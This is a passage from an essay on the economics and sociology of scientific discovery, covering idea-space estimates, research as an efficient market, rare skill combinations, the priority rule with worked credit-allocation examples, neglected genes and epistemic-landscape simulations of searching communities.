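In *The Size and Shape of "Idea Space"*, Spencer (2012) tried to measure the space directly, using ideas from a large system for collecting and managing them. He scored the similarity of two ideas by dividing the number of features they share by the number that at least one of them has. If two ideas have ten features each and share five, their similarity is 5/15, or one third. The space behaved as if it had about 14 dimensions, regardless of where the ideas came from or what they were about. Spencer then used the distance at which people judge two ideas "practically identical" to estimate that there are 6 billion ideas in all, a calculation he calls whimsical in the abstract of the paper.

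Each point in Spencer's space of six billion ideas is probably a rough description that covers many different projects. Six billion is roughly the number of ways to make 14 choices with five options each. At one idea a day, the ten million researchers from the start of this section could go through them all in 600 days, so if each point were a single project, humanity should have run out of ideas long ago.

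The estimate also depends heavily on how close two ideas must be for people to count them as identical. In 14 dimensions, raising the maximum distance by 10% would reduce the total to about 1.6 billion, and lowering it by 10% would increase the total to about 26 billion. Halving the distance would multiply the total by more than 16,000. Kornish and Ulrich's totals more than halved when they loosened their rule for matching ideas, and Spencer's would change much more. The number of dimensions is the more useful result because it doesn't depend on the distance people choose.

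The size of the space matters less for duplication if researchers all start from the same part of it. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that this is why distant people make the same discovery at the same time. They picture a culture as a field with many dimensions, in which words, concepts and papers have positions that a computer can learn from large collections of text. Each person's thinking follows a path through the field, and everyone's paths together make up the field. Two researchers who have never met may take the same next step because, like Darwin and Wallace, they have absorbed the same literature. The historian Paul Forman similarly argued in 1971 that the surrounding culture affects which scientific ideas people can imagine.

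Guilbeault and colleagues claim that we can now predict which papers will be twins by measuring the field around a scientific community. But their main evidence on twins is Kim and colleagues' work with future vectors, which depend partly on citations that papers receive after publication. This method can recognise twins afterwards, which is much easier than predicting them. To show that the field causes the convergence, someone would have to measure the field before the discoveries are made and forecast which researchers will make the same one.

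They also cite experiments in which large, separate groups invented categories for unfamiliar things. The groups' categories were surprisingly similar, even though the members had quite different preferences and associations. This supports the claim that people converge, but they could converge because human minds are alike rather than because the groups shared a culture. A shared culture is also hard to separate from shared prerequisites. A new instrument changes the literature and makes new experiments possible, so researchers who have the same idea soon afterwards may have been reading the same papers, using the same instrument, or both.

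### What holds a search back

None of these limits comes from a shortage of combinations. A field can have more combinations than it could ever test and still make little progress, and the reasons for this call for different remedies.

Nobody can complete an idea while one of its components is missing, however many people work on it. Tria and colleagues give the example of sharing video over the internet, which was impossible when connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. More researchers would have helped only by making connections faster.

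If the parts exist but testing them is expensive, progress depends on the budget, as in Weitzman's model. More researchers or cheaper tests then produce roughly proportionally more ideas, if people test different things. Researchers who share methods don't, so cheaper tests mostly let them get through the same candidates sooner. Their field would gain more from someone who considers different variables, although most of what that person tries will probably fail.

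All of these limits held back the light bulb. Nobody could make a practical one until there were good vacuum pumps and a steady supply of electricity. Thomas Edison then had to test thousands of filament materials, because no theory could predict which would last. In England, Joseph Swan, who had the same pumps and also knew that carbon could glow without melting, made a carbon filament too.

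## Is research like an efficient market, in which good ideas are quickly taken?

Edison and Swan both arrived at the carbon filament, as if the idea were available to whoever got there first. Economists describe profitable trades in much the same way. According to the *efficient-market hypothesis*, the price of a share already reflects the information that traders have about it, so an investor can't expect to beat the market by acting on what everyone already knows. The economists Sousa and Howden stress that a price can reflect what traders know and still be badly wrong.

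Contributors to the online forum LessWrong often apply the efficient market hypothesis outside finance. In July 2021, a language-processing researcher who writes there as libai argued that research is roughly efficient too, because most solvable problems have already been solved. On this view, a problem that someone could solve today is like a $20 bill on the pavement. The first person to publish the solution picks up the bill, and nobody else can then publish the same solution.

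Libai's main example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that broke records on the field's standard tests. Researchers rushed to apply it to every important language problem, and libai says they had finished the straightforward applications by mid-2019. Libai is therefore suspicious of any fairly obvious idea that people have had the tools to try for three years or more. An idea is more promising if the tools are only a few months old, or if it needs data or a combination of insights that hardly anyone else has.

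How suspicious we should be of an unpublished idea depends on how many people would have tried it. Suppose an idea has an even chance of working, ten researchers could have tried it, and anyone who succeeded would have published. If each of them had a 30% chance of trying it, the fact that nobody has published it should lower our estimate of the chance that it works from 50% to about 3%. If each had only a 3% chance of trying it, our estimate should fall only to 42%.

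Libai also guessed that if a team had not published its paper at one of the main language-processing conferences, someone else would almost certainly have published something very similar within one or two years. If "almost certainly" means a 90% chance within two years, the chance of rediscovery is about 68% a year, compared with the 2–3% a year implied by Clancy's estimates for academic research. Language processing is a crowded field, which may explain some of the gap. But "very similar" is a looser standard than "the same", and nobody has tested the guess.

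### When ideas go quickly

Good ideas will be taken quickly if many people can find them, their value is visible in advance, they are easy to try, and the finder is rewarded. The idea of using Google's language model BERT met all four conditions. Many researchers could use it, standard tests showed whether it helped, Google released it for free, and a better score was enough to publish a paper.

Even in a large field, few people may be able to find a particular idea. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* is a way to approximate, by random sampling, quantities that are too hard to calculate exactly. Physicists invented it in the early 1950s, and a 1970 paper in *Biometrika*, a leading statistics journal, generalised its most common version. Bayesian statisticians, who use data to update probabilities, could have applied it directly to many of their problems, but they didn't take it up until around 1990.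 Radford Neal, a statistician who raised the case in reply to libai, doubted that anyone had considered the method and rejected it. He thought nobody had known both what the physicists' methods could do and where Bayesian statisticians needed better ways to calculate.

Neal's other example shows that people can overlook an idea's value even after its inventor has published it. An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair mistakes. Shannon had proved that codes could approach a channel's maximum rate, but he didn't provide a practical one. Robert Gallager published his low-density parity-check codes in 1963. For many years afterwards, textbooks stated that practical codes were unlikely ever to come close to the maximum rate. In 1996 David MacKay and Neal showed that a slight variation on Gallager's codes comes very close to it, and engineers now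 use these and related codes widely.

A common explanation for the neglect is that the computers of the 1960s were too slow to decode Gallager's codes, but this explains the first decade of neglect better than the third. Neal saw no good reason for the delay and blamed tunnel vision among researchers, who didn't expect to do much better than existing codes and could always publish another variation on them. A few years before 1996, other engineers had come about as close to the limit with a different design, turbo codes, and their success may have made people more willing to look at Gallager's codes again.

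Gallager's codes show that good ideas aren't always used quickly, but they don't show that good ideas are discovered slowly. Wentworth argued in 2020 that discovery and use work differently in academia. A few traders who notice a mistake in a share price can correct it, even if everyone else misses it. But a field adopts a better theory only when most of its members can see that it is better.

Ideas also vary in how hard they are to try. Anyone can buy a share in seconds, but testing a research idea may require a laboratory or years of training. An economist with a new doctorate who suspects that her methods would help biologists study proteins would have to give up a comfortable career and start again in a new subject, with a high risk of finding nothing. Such opportunities can go untaken for a long time, even if several people suspect they exist.

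In another reply to libai, someone objected that most solvable problems remain unsolved because nobody values the answer. This person had wanted to know which proteins are in the fluid of connective tissue and found no paper on it, although a suitable laboratory could easily have measured them. Libai then narrowed the claim to problems that are both solvable and important. But solving even an important problem may not be profitable. For example, a drug company has little reason to test an old, unpatented medicine against a new disease, because its rivals can sell the same medicine if the trial succeeds.

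Libai answered that rewards can change quickly. When Covid-19 arrived, researchers from many fields, including libai, turned to problems that few had cared about in 2019. This supports a narrower claim, that researchers are quick to take the ideas their field rewards. But if "good" just means "rewarded", the claim means little more than that researchers respond to incentives. It leaves open whether they find the ideas that would be most useful to everyone else.

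### Prices and bets

Research also lacks the mechanism that makes markets efficient. A trader who learns that a company is worth more than people think will buy its shares, which pushes up the price. Other traders can learn from the higher price even if she never explains her reasons. If she thinks the company is worth less than people think, she can borrow shares, sell them, and profit by buying them back more cheaply if the price falls. Her selling also helps correct the price.

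Researchers have no price that shows how promising other people think an untried idea is. Citations and grants give some guidance, but mostly about ideas people are already pursuing. A scientist who has good reason to think a problem is ready to be solved often keeps quiet about it, like the experimental biologists in Hong and Walsh's survey. People who try an idea and fail seldom publish the failure, so an outsider can't easily tell an idea that nobody has tried from one that ten people have tried without success.

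Investors can buy a stock they think is undervalued or bet against one they think is overvalued, but researchers cannot do this with ideas. Someone who thinks a neglected method is better usually has to develop it, and someone who thinks a popular theory is wrong has to persuade the people who believe it. Both take far more work than placing a trade, and arguing against a popular theory may bring no reward.

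Financial markets stay efficient only because some people act as if they weren't. Econlib, an economics website, explains that if everyone believed prices already reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to gather more, and prices would stop reflecting it. But even small errors in prices give speculators a reason to look for them. Researchers would also stop looking if they all believed that others had already taken the good ideas, but they would have no prices to show them what they were missing.

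### Rare combinations of skills

Wentworth accepts that easy opportunities tend to be taken quickly, but argues in *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019) that people can avoid much of the competition by combining skills. It is hard to become one of the world's leading experts in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, or in macroeconomic modelling. It is much easier to become good enough at both that nobody else is better at both. Someone who does this is on the *Pareto frontier* of the two skills, and may be the best-qualified person in the world for some problems that need both.

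He argues that competitors don't take all these opportunities because there are too many combinations of skills. Among 100 specialties, he counts 10,000 pairs, a million triples, and about 10³⁰ combinations of any size. The first two figures include repeats, but the 4,950 different pairs and 161,700 different triples still far outnumber the 100 specialties.

The number of competitors falls quickly as more skills are required. Out of 8 billion people, 80 million are in the top 1% at any given skill. If skills are independent, only one in a hundred of those people is also in the top 1% at a second skill, and each further skill divides the number by a hundred again. If skills tend to go together, the numbers fall much more slowly. The last column of the table shows the numbers if a tenth of the people who have the earlier skills also have the next one.

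| Skills at the top 1% | People who have them all, if skills are independent | If a tenth of those with the earlier skills have the next |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80 million | 80 million |
| Two | 800,000 | 8 million |
| Three | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| Four | 80 | 80,000 |

With this correlation, someone with three of the skills has a hundred times as many rivals, and someone with four has a thousand times as many. The most useful combinations in research, such as mathematics and programming, are probably also among the most correlated, because people often learn them together.

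When people succeed by combining two fields, knowledge of those fields can also become more correlated. One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of statistics and gerontology, the study of ageing. If a few people do well by combining them, gerontology courses will start to require statistics and journals will publish more statistical papers. Eventually most gerontologists will know statistics, and the combination will no longer be an advantage. This is close to what the market analogy predicts, except that it may take as long as training a new generation of researchers.

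A rare combination of skills is not enough by itself. Wentworth points out that few interesting problems require both table tennis and sprinting, and that someone whose nearest rivals have almost the same mix of skills has an advantage on very few problems. The top 1% of the whole population, about 80 million people, is also a low standard for research. Far fewer people could do original work in statistics, so useful combinations are rarer than the table suggests. But two specialists can work together if they find each other and learn enough of each other's subject to recognise a shared problem.

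A scarcity of people with a rare combination of skills helps a researcher who has it, but can hurt everyone else. Screwtape, in *The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom* (2024), points out that a task will remain undone if nobody has all the skills it needs. Andy Weir could write the novel *The Martian* because he knew about both writing and space travel, but Screwtape has never heard of an equivalent about car repair. The delay in applying Markov chain Monte Carlo to Bayesian statistics seems to be an example from research. Anyone who knew both subjects in 1960 would have had little competition, but statisticians didn't get the method until about thirty years later.

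Screwtape also imagines people dividing a fixed number of points among their skills, so that being excellent at one means being worse at others. People who excel at several skills would then be even rarer than if the skills were independent. But Screwtape warns that skills can look negatively correlated when they aren't. If a university admits students on the sum of their mathematical and verbal scores, it rejects people who are weak at both. Among those it admits, the best mathematicians may have lower verbal scores on average, even if the two scores rise together in the population. Researchers who judge by their colleagues could likewise overestimate how rare a combination of skills is.

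### Secrets in technology

In September 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether a small group could find an idea that would suddenly put it far ahead of everyone else. They called such an idea a *secret*, a term they took from the investor Peter Thiel. They disagreed partly about how efficiently people find secrets as the potential reward grows.

Christiano relied on the generalisations that making a technology valuable usually takes a lot of work and that more people work on a technology when the returns are larger. The more people have searched an area, the less likely it is that a small idea there could still have a big effect. He thought the Wright brothers had few rivals because the first aeroplanes were not worth much. Aeroplanes became important only after many further improvements, and by then they had attracted an industry.

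Yudkowsky agreed that technologies often take a lot of work, but he didn't think this was enough to support Christiano's conclusion. The work would also have to be very expensive, several groups would have to invest heavily before anyone succeeded, and partial success would have to pay well along the way. Sometimes, he said, a project needs 20 or 200 people, and nobody has built anything nearly as good beforehand. He compared this with a second-hand story that Steve Jobs couldn't find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, despite having billions of people to choose from and almost unlimited money. Christiano replied that differences between people are weak evidence about technologies, and that batteries, solar panels and computers improve gradually in most years.

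Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that "even a perfectly efficient market isn't omniscient". Investors can price only what somebody knows, so an undiscovered fact about physics can surprise them all. Suppose someone in 1800 had learned that new physics would make it possible to build bombs that could destroy cities. The history of steam engines and telescopes would have been almost no help in predicting how destructive the bombs would be, because that depended on the physics.

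Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that a regularity can be evidence even if nobody can explain it. If, in field after field, new discoveries very rarely have a large immediate effect, there is probably a reason, and without further information we should expect the pattern to continue. In his example, if one technology in 20 has made a sudden jump, we should start by giving the next one a 5% chance of doing so. We should then adjust that estimate as we learn about the technology itself, for instance raising it if we learn that a bomb will rely on entirely new physics.

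Bensinger accepted this form of argument as valid but doubted that it was strong enough to make a sudden breakthrough seem absurd. Shah's regularity is a good reason to expect few secrets, but a record of 20 technologies can't justify a probability far below 5%. And if the effects of technologies vary enormously, one exception could matter more than the other 19 cases combined.

### Rival AI laboratories

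Christiano also predicted that progress in AI would become smoother as the field grew, because it is harder to greatly improve something people have already spent a lot of money on. Later events give this some support. AI companies now spend far more than in 2021, and rivals often release a model of comparable ability within months of the leader.

A short lead shows that competitors can catch up quickly, but not how they do it. Two laboratories may have had the same idea independently. Or one may have learned it from the other's papers, hired people who knew about it, or trained its model on the answers of the other's model. Even a release with no explanation of the method shows that a result is possible, which may persuade a rival to spend more on an approach it had doubted.

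AI laboratories whose models get the same score on a test may not have had the same idea. The tests measure what a model can do, and one laboratory can match another's score by using more computing power instead of a better method. Unlike two solved structures of the same protein, two models with the same score can also differ in their design and training data.

The gap between a leader's release and a rival's similar one is some evidence of whether the rival copied. If developing a model takes six months and the rival releases its model two weeks after the leader, it can't have copied the leader's release, although it may have heard about the idea earlier. If the gap is a year, the rival had time to copy, but it may instead have had the idea first and lacked the chips to use it.

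Models with published *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, have the same problem. If they trail the best private models by several months, the delay includes both the time to learn or rediscover the ideas and the time to raise money, obtain chips and train the model.

Separating independent discovery from copying would require dated records of what each laboratory had tried before its rival's release, like the confidential uploads in the Protein Data Bank. Even those records would cover only ideas that at least one laboratory had tried. Several laboratories could follow one another closely for years while all overlooking a better method, as most coding theorists overlooked Gallager's.

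## Do rewards for being first spread researchers out or crowd them together?

Most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. Under this custom, called the *priority rule*, solving an important problem brings more credit, but important problems also attract more rivals, which makes each researcher less likely to be first. If the fear of rivals is strong enough, researchers will spread over many problems and methods; otherwise they will crowd onto a few.

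### Prize-seekers and truth-seekers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) argues that ambitious researchers may divide up the work better than researchers who care only about the truth. He imagines chemists in 1787 who think the old phlogiston theory is 51% likely to be true and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry 49%. If they all work on the more likely theory, nobody develops Lavoisier's until an experiment reverses the percentages, and then everybody switches at once. A sensible planner would have kept some chemists on each theory. Kitcher thinks geology benefited in the 1920s and 1930s from a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, who kept working on continental drift after physical arguments seemed to rule it out.

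In his main example, many chemists want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, which is less promising. Truth-seekers who each want the best chance of finding the answer will all use X-rays, so none of them will ever find the structure if X-rays can't reveal it.

Now suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* workers is

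*p* × (1 − *e*^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the chance with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Let *p* be 60% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, let *k* be 0.5, and assume, as Kitcher does for simplicity, that the two methods never both succeed. If 30 chemists all use X-rays, the community has a 60% chance of success and each chemist has a 2% chance of the prize. The first to switch to models would have a 12% chance. Others will follow until about 20 chemists are using X-rays and 10 are building models. Everyone then has about a 3% chance of the prize, and nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is now 90%, almost exactly what the best possible split would give.

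Truth-seekers could do equally well if they cared about the community's success and agreed on who would take the less promising method. Kitcher argues that selfish people can achieve the same result without an agreement. But they need to know roughly how many others are using each method, which is hard to find out in a secretive field.

The prize can also fail to divide the chemists when a method achieves little until enough people use it. Suppose model-building needs nine chemists to reach its full 30% chance of success. In another version of Kitcher's formula, a lone model-builder then has only a 1% chance, compared with 2% if she stays with X-rays, so nobody switches. If a laboratory of three switched together, each member's chance would be 2.6%, and other chemists would then have reason to join them. Kitcher concludes that science can benefit if laboratory directors have the power to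 move a whole group. In his formula, the number of people a method needs grows with the size of the community, so large communities are the most likely to stay with one method.

Another philosopher, Michael Strevens, used this kind of reasoning in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) to explain why science has a priority rule. He treats the rule as a way to divide people among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible, though it looks unfair because a scientist who was a week from the same discovery may get almost nothing. He argues that the rule works especially well when a second success adds little to the first, as is usual in science.

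### Ten researchers and two problems

A small example shows where the priority rule can stop short of the best division. Ten researchers each choose between problem A, worth 10, and problem B, worth 4. Each has a 20% chance of solving the problem she chooses. If several people solve the same problem, one of them, chosen at random, gets all the credit. When *n* researchers choose A, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so the expected value of their work is

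10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

The same formula with 4 in place of 10 gives the expected value of the work on B.

| On A | On B | Total expected value | Expected credit for each researcher on A | Expected credit for each researcher on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.93 | 0.89 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 9.46 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2 | 9.76 | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 3 | 9.85 | 1.13 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 4 | 9.74 | 1.23 | 0.59 |

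The best split is seven researchers on A and three on B, but all ten will choose A. When all ten are on A, each expects 0.89 in credit, and anyone who moved to B would expect 0.80. No other split can last, because someone on B could always expect more credit by moving to A. With seven on A and three on B, for example, a researcher on B expects 0.65 but would expect 1.04 after moving to A.

The tenth researcher on A adds only 0.27 to the total, because the other nine would probably have solved the problem without her. She still expects 0.89 in credit, most of which she takes from the others. On B she would expect 0.80 in credit and add the same amount to the total.

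If researchers arrived one at a time and each went where she would add most, the sixth would be the first to work on B. Under the priority rule, nobody works on B until there are twelve researchers. If everyone who solved a problem received full credit, each researcher on A would expect a credit of 2 however crowded it was, and nobody would ever choose B. So the priority rule spreads researchers better than full credit for everyone, as Strevens would expect, but much less than would be best. It worked almost perfectly for Kitcher's chemists because there were 30 of them, and either method needed only about ten to come close to its maximum benefit.

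### Correcting the split with unequal credit

Kleinberg and Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, show that a research community can be made more productive by giving some questions more credit than they seem to deserve, and by giving some researchers more than what seems their share. People have long complained about both.

In the ten-researcher example, the community could give a solution to B more credit than it is worth. If solving B earned 7 instead of 4, seven researchers would choose A and three would choose B, and nobody would gain by switching. Any amount between about 6.4 and 7.6 would produce the same split.

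Kleinberg and Oren's result also gives a reason to honour difficult work so highly. As *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarises it, a community may have to over-reward its key challenges to make sure that someone solves them. Suppose we replace B with a problem worth 20, twice as much as A, but so hard that each researcher has only a 4% chance of solving it. A researcher working on it alone would again expect 0.80 in credit, so all ten would stay on A. The best split is five researchers on each problem, and the community could achieve it by giving the hard problem about 35 in credit instead of 20.

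Giving some researchers more than their share can work too. Suppose the ten researchers are ranked by fame, and the most famous one to solve a problem gets all the credit. The five most famous will choose A. The sixth would get credit on A only if all five failed, which makes A worth 0.66 to her, so she chooses B. If the rest choose in order of fame, the seventh and ninth go to A and the eighth and tenth to B, which gives the best split. Each researcher's expected credit equals what she adds to the work of those above her. This may be efficient, but it is hard on the tenth researcher, who could solve her problem and still get no credit.

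A dislike of being scooped can also help. In an unreviewed student paper, Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) added a penalty for being scooped to Kleinberg and Oren's model. In the original model, the best possible division of identical researchers can be worth up to twice as much as the one they settle into. The penalty keeps that ratio below 1.5. In the ten-researcher example, if being scooped felt as bad as losing 1 in credit, one person would move to B, and the total would rise from 8.93 to 9.46. Structural biologists' exaggerated fear of rivals may therefore do some good by keeping them off crowded problems.

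By the same logic, giving the losers more credit would increase crowding. If everyone who solved A after the first person received half the credit, A would be worth at least 1 to each researcher no matter how many joined, and nobody would choose B. But if losers get little credit, researchers who are afraid of losing may rush their work.

### Races and careless work

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a scientist who decides how much to invest in starting a project, and then how long to work on it before publishing. The project has a *potential P*, which is what it would be worth if she did it perfectly. Its *quality Q* is the share of that potential she achieves, and it rises with the time *m* she spends, though more and more slowly. She can't see whether she has a rival or how far the rival has got. Her expected reward is

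*e*^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

where *r* measures how much she prefers rewards sooner, π is her chance of finishing first, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of the project's value that go to the first and second team.

Suppose one more month would raise the quality of a researcher's work from 80% to 88%, a tenth more. It would also raise the chance of a rival team publishing first from zero to 20%, and the second team to publish gets half as much credit as the first. Her expected share of the credit would fall by a tenth, which slightly outweighs the gain in quality (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), so she publishes now. If she were patient and had no rival, she would spend the extra month.

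*P* multiplies the whole reward, so it doesn't directly affect how long she should work. It has an indirect effect because scientists invest more in starting a promising project, which makes a rival more likely. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do the most important projects fastest and least well.

Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, which they had also used to measure scooping. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from what was known before anyone solved it, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They judged quality by standard measures of a structure's precision and its fit to the experimental data. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two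 months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain why quality falls with potential, though important proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for complexity hardly changed the results. The US government also funds structural-genomics groups to solve a wide variety of structures, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams'. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall just as steeply with potential for these groups, but it falls less. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers told to imagine more competition also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

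Later teams recover most of the lost quality when they solve the same structure again, but this usually takes a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 on improving rushed structures. Much of this work is duplication that the first teams could have prevented by taking longer.

The effect on where people work was smaller than in the ten-researcher example. Even with the 4-point rise, the great majority of promising structures were not in a race that the archive could detect. Researchers don't all work on the most valuable protein, perhaps because there are thousands to choose from and each laboratory is equipped for only some of them. The example of the structural-genomics groups suggests that paying some researchers to work on what others neglect could spread people out without changing how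 science gives credit.

### Genes that everyone studies

Biomedical researchers concentrate heavily on certain human genes. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that the 16% of genes with a publication by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. About 5% of genes accounted for half of all publications. Exploratory grants from the US National Institutes of Health that required no preliminary results funded work on largely the same genes.

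Some of this attention makes sense, because the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in a genome-wide survey. But they received 13 times as much attention. Stoeger and colleagues could also predict fairly well how much researchers had published on a gene from properties that affect how easy it is to study, such as its length and how much of its product cells make. Their predictions improved when they included how much researchers had published on the related genes in mice, flies and other animals. At the rate of progress they observed, studying every gene adequately would take at least fifty years.

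Most of this is probably crowding, not duplication, but it leaves promising targets neglected even after an experiment has pointed to them. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. Together, they found 18,295 genes whose activity changed in at least one experiment, but their titles and abstracts named only 161. An abstract has room for only a few genes, but those 161 were far better known than the full 18,295, which had received about as much earlier attention as human genes in general. Later papers that cited the studies also focused mostly on well-known genes. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reported the same pattern in early Covid-19 research, although it was then too soon to tell how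 much the ignored genes mattered.

Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on well-known genes, although there was no clear difference for genome-wide studies. We would expect the opposite if researchers were crowding onto well-known genes for the credit. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of studying obscure genes, because it covers only published papers. A researcher who spends three years on an obscure gene and finds nothing has no paper to count. Stoeger and colleagues also warn that working on little-studied genes may put a young scientist's career at risk.

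The practical difficulty of studying a neglected gene may matter more than the credit for being first. Among the yes-or-no factors Richardson and colleagues tested, the best predictor of whether an abstract would name a gene was whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid for it. Plasmids are rings of DNA that laboratories use to work with genes. Researchers may choose genes because such tools exist, or make the tools for genes they have already chosen. Either way, the first person to study an obscure gene has to work without them, much like Kitcher's lone model-builder. A larger reward for being first might not be enough to overcome this difficulty, but shared tools for neglected genes could make it worthwhile for several laboratories to start.

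### How much duplication is useful?

In the ten-researcher example, a second solution to A is worth nothing, which assumes that the first is correct. The philosopher Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the priority rule depends on assumptions like this. Many published findings fail to replicate, and the priority rule discourages people from repeating experiments because they can't be first. Races do produce some replication by accident, as when the Leiden team confirmed Irvine's result by publishing the enzyme structure that Irvine had already solved. But these accidental checks happen mostly on popular problems, and they stop once other teams learn of the result.

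Duplicated effort also insures against failure, as Merton argued. With one researcher on A, there is an 80% chance that nobody solves it, and with seven the chance is 21%. The second figure holds only if the seven succeed or fail independently. If they all used the same method, and it worked either for everyone or for no one, they would be no more likely to succeed than one researcher. Researchers therefore provide much better insurance if they use different methods, which is the kind of division Kitcher wanted.

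More people can also solve a problem sooner. If each researcher on A has a 20% chance of solving it in any year, one researcher will take five years on average, seven will take about 1.27 years, and ten about 1.12. The last three researchers save less than two months. Two months can matter a great deal when the result is the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein, which vaccine developers needed in 2020. For most proteins, it probably matters little to anyone except the competing researchers.

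So the best amount of duplication is often well above zero. On average, two of the ten researchers solve their problem, however they divide. If all ten work on A, about 1.1 of those two solutions repeat someone else's. At the best split, seven and three, about 0.7 do. A field could therefore be dividing its people as well as possible even if a third of its solutions were duplicates. If it had no duplicates at all, it might have too few people on its most important problems.

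Counting replication as a benefit justifies more duplication, though not necessarily as much as the rewards produce. Suppose a second solution to A were worth another 2 because it confirmed the first. The best split would then be eight and two. But if the first to solve a problem still got all the credit, all ten researchers would choose A.

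## What do models of searching communities show?

The ten researchers in the previous example knew what each problem was worth and how likely they were to solve it. Real researchers have to find this out by trying things and watching what others try. Organisation theorists and philosophers use computer simulations to study communities that learn this way. Each simulated researcher follows a simple rule, such as copying the most successful neighbour, and the programmer measures what the whole community finds.

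### Exploration and exploitation

Many of these models build on a distinction in James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) between *exploration* (searching, experimenting and taking risks) and *exploitation* (refining and using what already works). A group that only explores runs many experiments but develops few of the results. If it only exploits, it can get stuck with a mediocre method.

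March argued that organisations tend to drift towards exploitation because it produces results sooner and more reliably. People also get better at whatever they practise, which makes continuing more rewarding. They can become so good at an inferior method that a better one looks worse when they first try it.

His simulation has an organisation of 50 people and a world of 30 facts. Each person starts with a random mixture of true beliefs, false beliefs and no opinion. The organisation also has an official set of beliefs, which starts out blank. In every round, people may adopt the official view on points where they disagree with it, and the official view may move towards the majority opinion of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the official ones. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, but some of these may be false.

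March found that an organisation ends up knowing more if its members are slow to adopt the official view, especially if the organisation is quick to revise that view by learning from them. It can learn only from members who disagree with the official view. If that view doesn't change and members have a 90% chance of adopting it on each point of disagreement in each round, only one disagreement in a thousand is left after three rounds. If the chance is 10%, 73% are left.

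This model shows how a group can lose knowledge that one of its members already had. But nobody in it checks a belief against the world or has a new idea. To study how groups find things that nobody knows, the simulated researchers need something to search.

### Mavericks and followers

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosophers Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), models research as a search across an *epistemic landscape*. Each point in the landscape is a research approach, meaning a combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. The point's height is the scientific significance of what the approach would reveal. The landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares with its opposite edges joined, and has two smooth hills on a flat plain where approaches would reveal nothing significant.

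The researchers start on the plain and can't see the hills. *Controls* ignore everyone else. They keep going if the ground rises and turn back if it falls. *Followers* look at the eight squares around them and move to the highest one that someone has already visited, if it is higher than their own. *Mavericks* move to one of the eight squares around them that nobody has visited, unless they have started going downhill.

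Mavericks seemed to do far better than the others. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that 400 mavericks explored 90% of the hills within 200 steps, while 400 followers explored 17% in 1,000. Adding just ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the share explored to 28%. They concluded that mavericks open up paths for followers, and that the best community would have a few mavericks and many followers, since being a maverick probably takes a lot of resources.

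In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson read the original program and found that two of the three rules did not work as described. Controls on the plain stood still 98% of the time. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher, but the program also let them move to one of equal height. A follower alone on the plain would take one step and then return to the square it had just left, since that square was visited and equally high. Most followers spent the whole simulation stepping back and forth between two squares.

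| Ten researchers | Both peaks found, as first reported | Average steps | Both peaks found, after correction | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The averages cover only the runs in which the researchers found both peaks. Alexander and colleagues seem to have started their researchers in clusters, which may be why the mavericks did worse than in the original.

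With the corrected rules, a hundred controls, who ignored one another, explored 67% of the hills in 200 steps, compared with 37% for mavericks and 23% for followers. Mavericks also no longer helped followers. When 50 mavericks joined 100 followers, the share explored by the followers fell from 23% to 21%, so the whole improvement came from the mavericks' own discoveries.

*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) later reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the rules can greatly affect the results. Both findings are compatible with Alexander and colleagues' criticism, since a result can be reproducible and still depend on a rule that makes no sense for real scientists.

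### How far researchers can see

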